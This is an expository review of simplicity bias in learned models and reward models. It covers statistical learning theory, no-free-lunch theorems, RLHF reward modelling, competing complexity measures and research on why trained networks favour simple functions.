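# Simplicity bias in learned models and reward models, and how it is justified

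## Choosing among hypotheses that fit the data

A machine-learning system turns a finite set of examples into a rule for new cases. Many rules fit any such set equally well but disagree about the new cases. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on the simpler of these rules. Researchers have found it in several kinds of neural network. They often cite it, under the old name of Occam's razor, to explain why such networks predict well, and sometimes to defend relying on them. The issue also arises for reward models, which are networks trained on people's judgements to score another system's outputs roughly as people would. "Simple" can mean several things here, such as a short description, a smooth curve or small weights. Before treating any of these as a reason to trust a rule, it helps to know how much the training data leave open.

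### The learning problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, introduce the theory with the example of a buyer at a market stall who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The buyer has already bought and eaten a few mangoes. Each mango is a point in a square, labelled "good" or "not good".

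A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to each input. Here, a hypothesis marks off a region of the square and labels every mango inside it good. The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses that the learning algorithm could return. It might contain only regions cut off by a single straight line, or it might also include regions with curved borders. In a neural network, each setting of the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) computes one function, and the class contains all of these functions.

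Two quantities describe how well a hypothesis h does. Its training error is the share of the training sample S that it labels wrongly:

L_S(h) = (number of examples (x, y) in S with h(x) ≠ y) / (number of examples in S)

Its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a new case (X, Y) from the source D:

L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

The buyer can compute the training error but not the true risk, because nobody knows D. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A rule that memorised the mangoes already eaten could have a training error of zero and a true risk of 40 per cent, a gap of 40 points.

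These definitions assume that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The assumption fails if the stall changes its supplier, because the buyer's record then describes a population of mangoes that is no longer on sale. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though they add that the dispute over why neural networks generalise does not depend on it. Even under this assumption, a low training error leaves many possibilities open, and in a small enough example we can count them.

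### What 64 labels leave open

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs made up of seven yes-or-no answers. There are 2^7 = 128 such inputs. A hypothesis assigns a yes or a no to each, so there are 2^128 hypotheses, about 3 × 10^38.

Suppose that training supplies the correct labels for 64 of the 128 inputs. Each label rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, so 2^64 of them, roughly 2 × 10^19, have a training error of zero. Every possible labelling of the other 64 inputs appears exactly once among these hypotheses, from entirely correct to entirely wrong. On any single unseen input, exactly half of them give "yes" and half give "no". Ten more labels would reduce the number of hypotheses about a thousandfold, but those left would still split evenly on every unlabelled input.

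A learner that picks at random among the hypotheses that fit the data should do no better than chance on unseen inputs, and Mingard and colleagues' random learner did no better. They also trained a ten-layer neural network to zero training error on 64 labels. It generalised well when the true rule was simple and badly when the rule was very complex. Both learners fitted the same data equally well, so the difference in how they generalised came from something other than the data.

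### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner return one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. The word "bias" here doesn't imply a fault. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) presents Mitchell's definition as a formal answer to David Hume's problem of induction, which asks how observed cases can support conclusions about unobserved ones.

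Bayesian and frequentist statisticians introduce the bias at different points, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). A Bayesian states it explicitly at the start as a prior, a weighting of hypotheses chosen before seeing the data. A frequentist introduces it during the analysis, by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. Both need a bias. For example, a Bayesian who tries to stay neutral by giving all 2^128 rules equal weight ends up with the even split just described.

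A bias can work by restriction, which excludes some hypotheses, or by preference, which keeps them all but favours some. In the seven-answer example, restricting the class to rules that depend on at most one answer leaves only 16 hypotheses: always yes, always no, and two for each answer. Sixty-four labels will almost always cut these down to one at most. But if the true rule combines two answers, the class does not contain it, and no amount of data will help. A learner that instead prefers rules that depend on few answers picks a one-answer rule if one fits the data, and moves on to two-answer rules if none does.

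Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls preferences of this kind soft inductive biases and argues that restricting the hypothesis space is unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Large networks appear to rely mostly on such preferences. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a commentary on what language models mean for linguistics, observes that the hard limits of a large network's hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints within it.

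Biases also differ in origin. Some are designed, as when an engineer adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective or a statistician writes down a prior. Others are implicit, meaning that they come from the architecture or the training procedure without anyone having written them into the objective. The textbook case, which Sterkenburg and colleagues take from earlier work, is linear regression with at least as many input features as data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. From a suitable starting point, it provably ends at the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest overall size, even though the objective has no term favouring small weights. Since nobody chose such a bias for a reason, it can be justified only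 after someone has identified it and can ask whether it suits the task.

### No free lunch

The even split among surviving hypotheses is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) state it for yes-or-no labels in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Any learning algorithm's error on inputs outside the training set, averaged with equal weight over every possible labelling of the inputs, is 1/2. This is because each labelling on which the algorithm does well has a counterpart that agrees on the training data but reverses every unseen label, and the algorithm does equally badly on that one.

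Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He accepted that, as a consequence, cross-validation, which compares methods on held-out data and keeps the best, is no better justified than a procedure that keeps the worst.

The no-free-lunch argument depends on weighting all labellings equally. Critics replied early on that this assumes a world in which observed examples carry no information about unseen ones, so the failure of learning follows trivially. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same objection in terms of compression. Nearly all randomly drawn labellings have no description much shorter than a full list, while the labels in real datasets compress well. Wolpert had already accepted that the world may not be like that, but argued that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that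 the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask in turn what supports the equal weighting, and find nothing that does. They seem right, but this does not justify replacing Wolpert's assumption with one more favourable to learning.

A weaker statement holds without any averaging. For every algorithm that maps data alone to a hypothesis, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, if the training sample covers no more than half of the possible inputs, there is a situation in which the algorithm's expected true risk exceeds 1/4 while another algorithm's is zero. This is a worst case over both the input distribution and the labels. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that this form of the theorem no longer applies once one knows that the inputs are concentrated on comparatively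 few cases, because that knowledge rules out the evenly spread inputs the theorem relies on.

Every learner needs a bias, so having one is not a flaw in neural networks. But no bias works well on every problem, so a bias cannot be trusted just because it favours simplicity. A more modest justification is still possible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard procedures take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user supplies. For any class of a suitable kind, theory can guarantee that, with enough data, the procedure will probably return something close to the best hypothesis in the class. This is enough to recommend minimising training error over maximising it, but it does not show that the class contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls such a justification model-relative and denies that any hypothesis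 class has an absolute justification.

### Learning from comparisons

The examples so far assume that somebody can supply the correct label. Developers want many things from a language model, such as tact or clarity, for which nobody can write down a correct output, but people can fairly easily judge which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt (covering about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT) and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the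 answer's score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, turns this into

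P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the answer that people chose scores two points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the weights to make the second case less common.

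Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score is harmless and leaves every ranking unchanged. A more serious ambiguity has the same origin as the 2^64 surviving rules. Each hypothesis is now a scoring function, and countless scoring functions agree on the tiny fraction of possible texts that the comparisons cover but differ on the rest. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on comparisons like those in their training data, and found that they diverged on data from a different source. They agreed least when their underlying language models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a run's random choices. The pretraining seed had therefore helped determine scores that the human judgements left open.

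The model that developers train to obtain high scores is called the policy. Lambert gives its usual objective, where x is a prompt and y the policy's answer:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

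Both methods strain the assumption that the answers come from a single source. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of earlier models' answers, but it must now score answers that optimisation has selected because they score well. *Helping or Herding?* found that disagreement between reward models tended to grow as optimisation continued. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a review of later work, concludes that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not necessarily yield a policy that behaves as people want.

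### Three questions inside "justify"

People who justify a learned model by its simplicity may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

People who appeal to simplicity bias may mean only that the bias exists. Researchers can establish this experimentally by choosing a measure of simplicity and then recording which hypotheses training produces.

People who call a simplicity bias justified may mean that it explains past success. This causal claim needs a comparison with what would have happened under a weaker bias. Mingard and colleagues made this comparison by varying the spread of their network's random starting weights. This weakened the network's bias towards simple functions, and it then made significantly more errors on simple targets. Even in this experiment, the bias explains the network's success only in combination with the simplicity of the targets.

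Or they may mean that the bias gives a reason to trust the model on cases that nobody has checked. A record of success cannot establish this alone, since it would require inferring future cases from past ones, which is the kind of inference Hume questioned. A further argument has to connect the bias to both the old cases and the new ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that much recent writing on neural networks skips this step. In their account, researchers identify an implicit bias, call it simplicity, and treat the label as a justification, whereas classical theory relied on theorems. Those theorems concern the size and flexibility of whole hypothesis classes, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

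A reward model's training may demonstrably favour simple scoring rules, and that tendency may be why the model predicts held-out comparisons so well. Its scores for text written by an optimised policy could still be worthless if none of those comparisons included such text.

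## What it means for a hypothesis to be simple

Researchers have proposed many measures of simplicity, which apply to different kinds of objects. Parameter count and VC dimension describe a whole hypothesis class. Other measures describe one function, one setting of a network's weights, or how quickly a learner picks up a rule. Two measures can rank the same pair of rules in opposite orders.

### Parameters and capacity

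The parameter count is the number of adjustable values that specify one hypothesis in a class. A straight line across the mango square has three parameters, a, b and c, in the rule "good if a × colour + b × softness + c is above zero". A border described by a quadratic equation has six.

VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how many labellings a class of hypotheses can fit. A class shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling them yes or no, it contains a hypothesis that gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

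Straight lines can shatter any three mangoes that do not lie on a line, because for each of the eight possible labellings, some line produces it. They cannot shatter four. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from the other three. The VC dimension is therefore 3, the same as the parameter count.

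A class needs at least 2^m hypotheses to shatter m inputs, so a class of M hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most log2 M. The 16 rules that depend on at most one of seven answers reach this limit, with a VC dimension of 4. The class of all 2^128 rules has a VC dimension of 128.

The family of rules "yes if sin(ax) is positive" has only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a/2π is written as a binary fraction. Doubling the input shifts the binary digits one place to the left, and whole turns don't affect a sine, so the sign at each input depends on a single digit: 0 makes it positive and 1 makes it negative. Labelling the inputs 1, 2 and 4 "yes, no, yes" therefore takes the digits 0, 1, 0, plus a final 1 so that no sine is exactly zero. Binary 0.0101 is 5/16, which gives a = 5π/8, and the three sines are 0.92, −0.71 and 1. The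 VC dimension is infinite because the digits of a can encode a list of labels of any length.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* reports two opposite reactions to the sine family. Vapnik concluded that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for few parameters, is "misleading and perhaps should be discarded". The computer scientist Pedro Domingos (1999) instead took the family as a reason to deny that VC dimension measures simplicity. Sterkenburg's own answer is that a family able to fit so many sets of data is complex in a legitimate sense, even if we can write it down briefly. The number of binary digits in a supports this answer, because fitting m labels takes about m digits, while the parameter count treats a as one number regardless of its length. On a computer that stores a in 32 bits, the family has at most 2^32 members and therefore a VC dimension of at most 32.

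A class of hypotheses can have low capacity even if none of its members is simple. For example, a class of three hypotheses, each an irregular list of 128 labels, has a VC dimension of at most 1, because shattering even two inputs would take four hypotheses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that in arguments from capacity, the simplicity of the individual hypotheses is "only incidental", and an arbitrary class of the same size would do as well. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives the example of a learner that considers only programs with prime serial numbers. Most of these programs are very long, but there are few enough of them that the usual guarantee still holds.

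The philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020) went further and described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that selects small classes of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he left out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm that rule out such a counterpart. The arithmetic of the three-member class is correct regardless of who is right about the algorithms.

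### Weights and shape

For a single trained network, the easiest measure to compute is the weight norm:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Gradient descent keeps the norm of the weights small in the linear regression example, but in a neural network the norm can change while the function stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this rescaling raises the norm of the pair from about 1.4 to 10.

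Smoothness measures avoid this problem by using only the outputs. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, describe one based on total variation. The researcher blends one image into another in small steps, records the network's score z for a label at each step, and adds up the changes:

total variation = Σ |z(q+1) − z(q)| / distance between the two images

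One measure of simplicity adds up the changes in a function's scores between two images, then averages this total over many pairs. The average is lower for smoother functions. Chang and colleagues object that the measure cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. Doubling every score doubles the total without changing which label scores highest. A steady rise and a sudden jump of the same height also get the same total.

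Their alternative uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, to separate coarse detail (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). They blend only one kind of detail at a time, then divide the network's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. They tested this ratio on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as they made its ReLU units progressively smoother. In one version of CLIP the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the measure based on total variation barely changed. In a larger version the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with a dip on the way. They assume that smoother units make a simpler function, so the results are direct evidence that the ratio detects smoothing but only indirect evidence that it detects simplicity.

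Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also follow the scores along a path between two data points, but fit a polynomial to them. If c_k is the coefficient of the term of degree k, then

effective degree = Σ k × |c_k|

Dividing the effective degree by Σ |c_k| gives a normalised version, which does not change when every score doubles. For example, coefficients of 2 at degree 1 and 1 at degree 4 give an effective degree of 6, or 2 after normalising. Sentences can't be blended word by word, so Zhang and colleagues blend the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. Anyone measuring a reward model this way would have to do the same.

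Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on division modulo 97, a task on which networks first memorise the examples and later generalise. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked near the point where the loss on unseen cases dropped, and then declined. The weight norm rose throughout. The network that generalised was therefore simpler than the earlier network by effective degree but more complex by weight norm. In a separate comparison of 27 training configurations for an image classifier, effective degree correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap. Networks with larger weight norms tended to have smaller gaps.

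### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. For a programming language L,

K_L(f) = length of the shortest program in L that computes f

No general method can compute this number, because it would have to determine which shorter programs eventually give the right output and which run forever. The length of any program that gives the right output is still an upper bound.

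*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because very many programs compute it, and proposes counting all of them, with more weight on shorter ones. For a finite list of labels, a classical theorem by Leonid Levin shows that the resulting measure differs from K-complexity by at most a constant, so the choice between them matters mainly when a few bits decide the ranking.

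Researchers often use a compression algorithm to estimate how complex a string is. Lempel-Ziv methods, the family behind ZIP files, read the string from left to right and start a new piece wherever it stops matching something earlier. More pieces mean higher estimated complexity. Mingard and colleagues applied a measure of this kind to a rule's list of 128 outputs. A list of 128 yeses takes two pieces, while an irregular list takes many more.

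These measures disagree about parity, the rule "yes if an odd number of the seven answers are yes". A short program can compute it by counting the yeses and checking whether the total is odd. Its list of outputs is also regular when the inputs are in counting order. The second half of the list is the first half with its two quarters swapped, which a Lempel-Ziv method can exploit. Shuffling the inputs removes that regularity from the list without changing the rule.

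Yet parity has the highest possible frequency. If we write yes as −1 and no as 1, every rule on seven answers is a weighted sum of products of answers, and the frequency of each product is the number of answers in it. Parity is the product of all seven. Changing any one answer reverses the output, so no rule on these inputs is less smooth. A researcher who found that networks avoid parity could report this as a bias towards simplicity or as an exception to one, depending on how they measure simplicity.

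Effective degree agrees with frequency in such cases. Zhang and colleagues build their fits from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which a short formula produces each member from the two before it. A few lines of code can therefore generate the degree-100 member, even though its effective degree is 100. This makes effective degree only a loose computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

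### Ease of learning

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", measures how easily a particular learner picks up a rule. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same inputs and the same learning algorithm. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, and both retrain after each one. A label to which the learner gave probability p costs −log2 p bits, so the total is

code length = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i, examples 1 to i − 1)

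A learner that gives each of the first ten labels a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 118 a probability of 0.99, needs about 11.7 bits to encode them all, while one that never improves on 1/2 needs 128. For a large network that sees each example only once, developers can compute the total code length by adding up the loss on each new batch, measured before the network trains on it.

The total depends on the learner as well as the rule. Under parity, changing any one answer flips the label, so a learner that extrapolates from similar inputs will have a high total. For a learner given the parity of the answers as a feature, only a few labels would add to the total.

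### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies Bayesian statistics to models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how precisely one must set the weights around a solution. Take all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks roughly as

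V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Halving the tolerated excess loss therefore takes about λ more bits of precision. For an ordinary quadratic minimum in d weights, λ is d/2, so each weight adds 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing, and a weight adds 1/4 if the loss grows as the fourth power of its distance from the minimum.

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) argues that the learning coefficient λ measures more than a program's length. He considers programs whose symbols a machine sometimes misreads. Each symbol normally adds up to 1/2 to λ, but a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings of it. Bayesian learning therefore favours the more error-tolerant of two equally long and accurate programs. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training has the same preference.

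Whether a low λ means a simple function at all is a matter of dispute. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the two have no necessary connection. A model with a single weight is enough to illustrate his objection:

f_w(x) = (2w − w²) × x²

At w = 0 this is the zero function, and at w = 1 it is x². A small error e in the weight changes the zero function by about 2e × x², but changes x² by only e² × x². With a squared loss, λ is 1/2 for the zero function and 1/4 for x², so the function that most people would call simpler has the higher coefficient. Skalse concludes that to explain why neural networks generalise, the theory needs further assumptions about how their weights map to functions.

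Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, and was never meant to be an intrinsic property of a function. He also agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. Skalse thought that low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in real networks. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much it helps to restate the problem in terms of λ.

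Later work supports part of the connection. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of Pythia, a family of open language models. The two correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, for compression methods such as storing the weights at lower precision. The paper also proves that, for large samples, the excess length of a certain code for the data depends on λ. These results link λ to the number of bits needed to describe a real network's weights, but a network whose weights take few bits to describe may still compute a function that has no short program in an ordinary programming language.

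### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, though it looks more objective than weight norm. For any one of the 2^128 rules, however irregular, we can define a new language in which the program "0" computes that rule and "1" followed by an old program does whatever the old program did. That rule now has a one-bit program, and the shortest program for every other rule is only one bit longer than before. Sterkenburg and colleagues, citing Domingos and Herrmann, conclude that no fact independent of the encoding determines which hypotheses are simple.

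The usual reply is the invariance theorem. If A and B are general-purpose languages, an interpreter for B written in A lets A run every B program. Hence

K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c_AB

where c_AB depends on the two languages but not on f. The same holds in the other direction with a constant c_BA. If f is more complex than g in language A by more than c_AB + c_BA bits, it is therefore more complex in B too. Smaller differences may reverse.

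A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters when hypotheses differ by millions of bits. But every rule on seven answers has a program of little more than 128 bits that lists its outputs, and even a compact interpreter can take hundreds of bits. At that scale, the theorem doesn't prevent two languages from ranking the rules in completely different orders. It also doesn't determine which of two larger hypotheses is simpler when their lengths are close.

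VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on the labellings that a class contains, not on the language used to describe its members. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that language matters again only if someone redescribes the inputs.

One might answer that people rarely choose contrived languages for describing hypotheses. In curve fitting, nearly everyone ranks polynomials by degree, which matches ranking them by capacity, since straight lines form a smaller class than quadratics. A neural network's architecture could also supply a natural code. If random weights produce the function f with probability P(f), then f has length −log2 P(f) in the code best suited to that architecture.

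This makes the code less arbitrary, but it does not show that the code suits the task. If "simple" just means "probable under this architecture", then the architecture favours simple functions by definition. A conclusion about prediction requires the further assumption that the rules behind real tasks are short in the same code. Even Skalse, who believes that networks favour functions of low complexity, acknowledges that the evidence fits many complexity measures and does not identify which one networks follow.

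Natural codes also differ between architectures. Suppose we scramble the pixels of every image in the same way. A fully connected network feeds every pixel to every unit in its first layer, so its structure does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. With the usual random weights, scrambling leaves a rule's code length unchanged. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so the same scrambling can make the rule's code much longer.

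Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. Anyone who defends a preference for small weights must also defend the parametrisation in which the weights are small. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* accepts that natural parametrisations may help explain why simple hypotheses often succeed, but for the reason Pearl gave, it denies that they justify preferring such hypotheses.

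The measures differ in what they apply to, which choices of description affect them, and whether anyone can compute them for a large network:

| Measure | Object measured | Dependence on coding | Computable for a large network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A hypothesis class as someone has parametrised it | Changes with the parametrisation | Yes |
| VC dimension | A hypothesis class | None on how one describes the hypotheses; some on how one describes the inputs | Only rough bounds |
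| Weight norm | One setting of the weights | Changes when weights are rescaled, even if the function stays the same | Yes |
| Total variation | One function, along paths between data points | None on the weights; depends on the scale of the outputs and the representation of the inputs | Yes, by sampling |
| Frequency | One function, or its sensitivity to coarse and fine detail | None on the weights; depends on the representation of the inputs | Exactly for small yes-or-no problems; by sampling for images |
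| Kolmogorov complexity | One function | Fixed only up to a constant that depends on the languages | No, only upper bounds |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | The list of a function's outputs | Depends on the compressor and the order of the inputs | Only for a sample of inputs |
| Effective degree | One function, along paths between data points | None on the weights; depends on the paths and the representation of the inputs | Yes, by sampling |
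| Prequential code length | A set of labelled data together with a learner | Depends on the learner and the order of the examples | Yes, most cheaply when training makes a single pass |
| Local learning coefficient | A solution within a given model and data source | Unaffected by smooth, reversible changes of the weights; depends on the model | Estimates only |

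## Why training finds simple functions

A trained network's preference for simple functions could come from its architecture, from the way its optimiser adjusts the weights, from a penalty that a developer adds, or from several of these at once. The source affects when the bias should weaken. For example, changing the optimiser may remove a bias that comes from the optimiser, but it should not remove one that comes from the architecture.

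### The map from weights to functions

Training adjusts a network's weights, but its predictions depend only on the function those weights compute. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that this imbalance is the fundamental reason large networks generalise.

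They tested the idea on rules with seven yes-or-no inputs, using a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units that can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible rules. They drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights, without training it, and counted how often each rule appeared. Some rules came up many times, though none should have come up twice if all were equally likely. All the frequent rules had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The r-th most common rule had probability roughly 1/(89r). If that curve holds for all 2^128 rules, the most and least likely differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the random weights had very little effect.

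A bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a rule of complexity 20 can have a probability of at most about one in a million, and a rule of complexity 40 at most about one in a trillion.

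The idea behind the bound is that frequent outputs are easy to describe. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle compute every P(f) and give each function a code word of about −log2 P(f) bits, so that common functions get short ones. The code word specifies f when combined with a description of the architecture and the weight distribution. If that description is short, a function that random weights often produce must have a short description too.

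This reasoning rules out functions that are both complex and common, but it does not show that any function is common. An architecture that gave every function the same probability, 2^−128, would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the theory gives the form of the bias without proving that the bias exists, so the evidence for that comes from their counts. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues later proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) that it exists in a very simple case, the perceptron, which is a single unit that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. With random weights, a perceptron favours functions that give nearly all inputs the same label, and such functions have short logical descriptions.

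To extend these results to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues also assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error. Training would then give roughly the same result as drawing random weights until some fit the data.

### Predicting what training finds

ReLU networks are a poor test of this explanation because their bias is hard to change and something else about them might be responsible for their success. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the seven-answer study, avoids this problem by using tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve and levels off for large signals. When the random weights have a large enough spread, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer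 to layer. Networks with random weights then compute complex rules much more often.

Even at the largest spread, which weakened the bias, Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest rules were about 10^25 times more probable than the average rule. But the number of rules of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If P(f) instead falls as 2^(−0.8K), each rule of complexity 20 is 2^80 times more likely than each rule of complexity 120, yet a random network is about a million times more likely to have complexity 120 than complexity 20. Consistent with this pattern, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at the smallest spread in the main comparison and concentrated on complex rules at the largest.

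They then used these distributions to predict the outcome of training. Let m be the number of training labels and ε the share of all 128 inputs that a rule gets wrong. The rule fits a random training set with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a rule that is wrong on 16 inputs fits 64 labels with a probability of about (7/8)^64, or 0.0002. The prediction is

share of trained networks with complexity K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

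where P(K) comes from untrained networks and the average covers the five most accurate rules of that complexity. Nothing in the formula describes gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of 1,000 training runs, for three target rules and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 labels. It reproduced the main features of the results at both spreads. With the strong bias, training usually found a rule simpler than the target, and with the weak bias, one more complex than the target. This is good evidence that sampling explains how complex the learned rules are, though a match in overall complexity doesn't show that the formula predicts which rule a network learns.

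The evidence from images is less direct. On photographs and handwritten digits, a larger spread again gave more complex random functions and more errors after training. But Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the (1 − ε)^m term for systems this large, so they argued by analogy with the smaller case.

An anonymous referee thought that the conclusion relied too much on small networks. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, the referee calls the set-up "extremely unrealistic" and suggests that the title should mention only ten-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists study magnetism through the Ising model, which leaves out most details of real magnets. Their small network can compute all 2^128 rules and overfits under some settings, so it presents the same puzzle as a large one. They also got similar results in the mathematical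 limit of infinitely wide networks. When the referee remained unconvinced, they added a test with 128 yes-or-no inputs, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple rules but networks with a slightly larger spread did not generalise at all. The two other referees recommended publication.

The reply shows that the effect does not depend on having only seven inputs or narrow layers. It does not settle whether the same source of bias is the main one in a large language model. Mingard and colleagues themselves write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

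### ReLU and other components

Random weights favour simple functions only in some architectures. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluated many small networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the outputs by frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures largely agreed. With ReLU units, virtually every network computed a simple function, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose steeply with both.

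Larger weights affect tanh and ReLU units differently. Doubling the weights into a tanh unit makes its S-shaped curve steeper, and with very large weights the curve is almost a sudden jump. Several layers of such jumps can produce a very irregular function. Doubling the weights and the threshold of a ReLU unit only doubles its output.

Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size for every type of unit. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels in the study. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. The number of units in a layer made no difference. Teney and colleagues also generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. Replacing its usual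 units with tanh or sine units made the text less compressible, while ReLU units made it more compressible.

These differences persist after training. One task was to add several whole numbers and classify the sum by its remainder. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three versions, but they generalised only on the lowest-frequency version. Some networks with other types of unit generalised on all three once the researchers had tuned a multiplier that controls how complex their random functions are. Others failed even with tuning, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough for generalisation.

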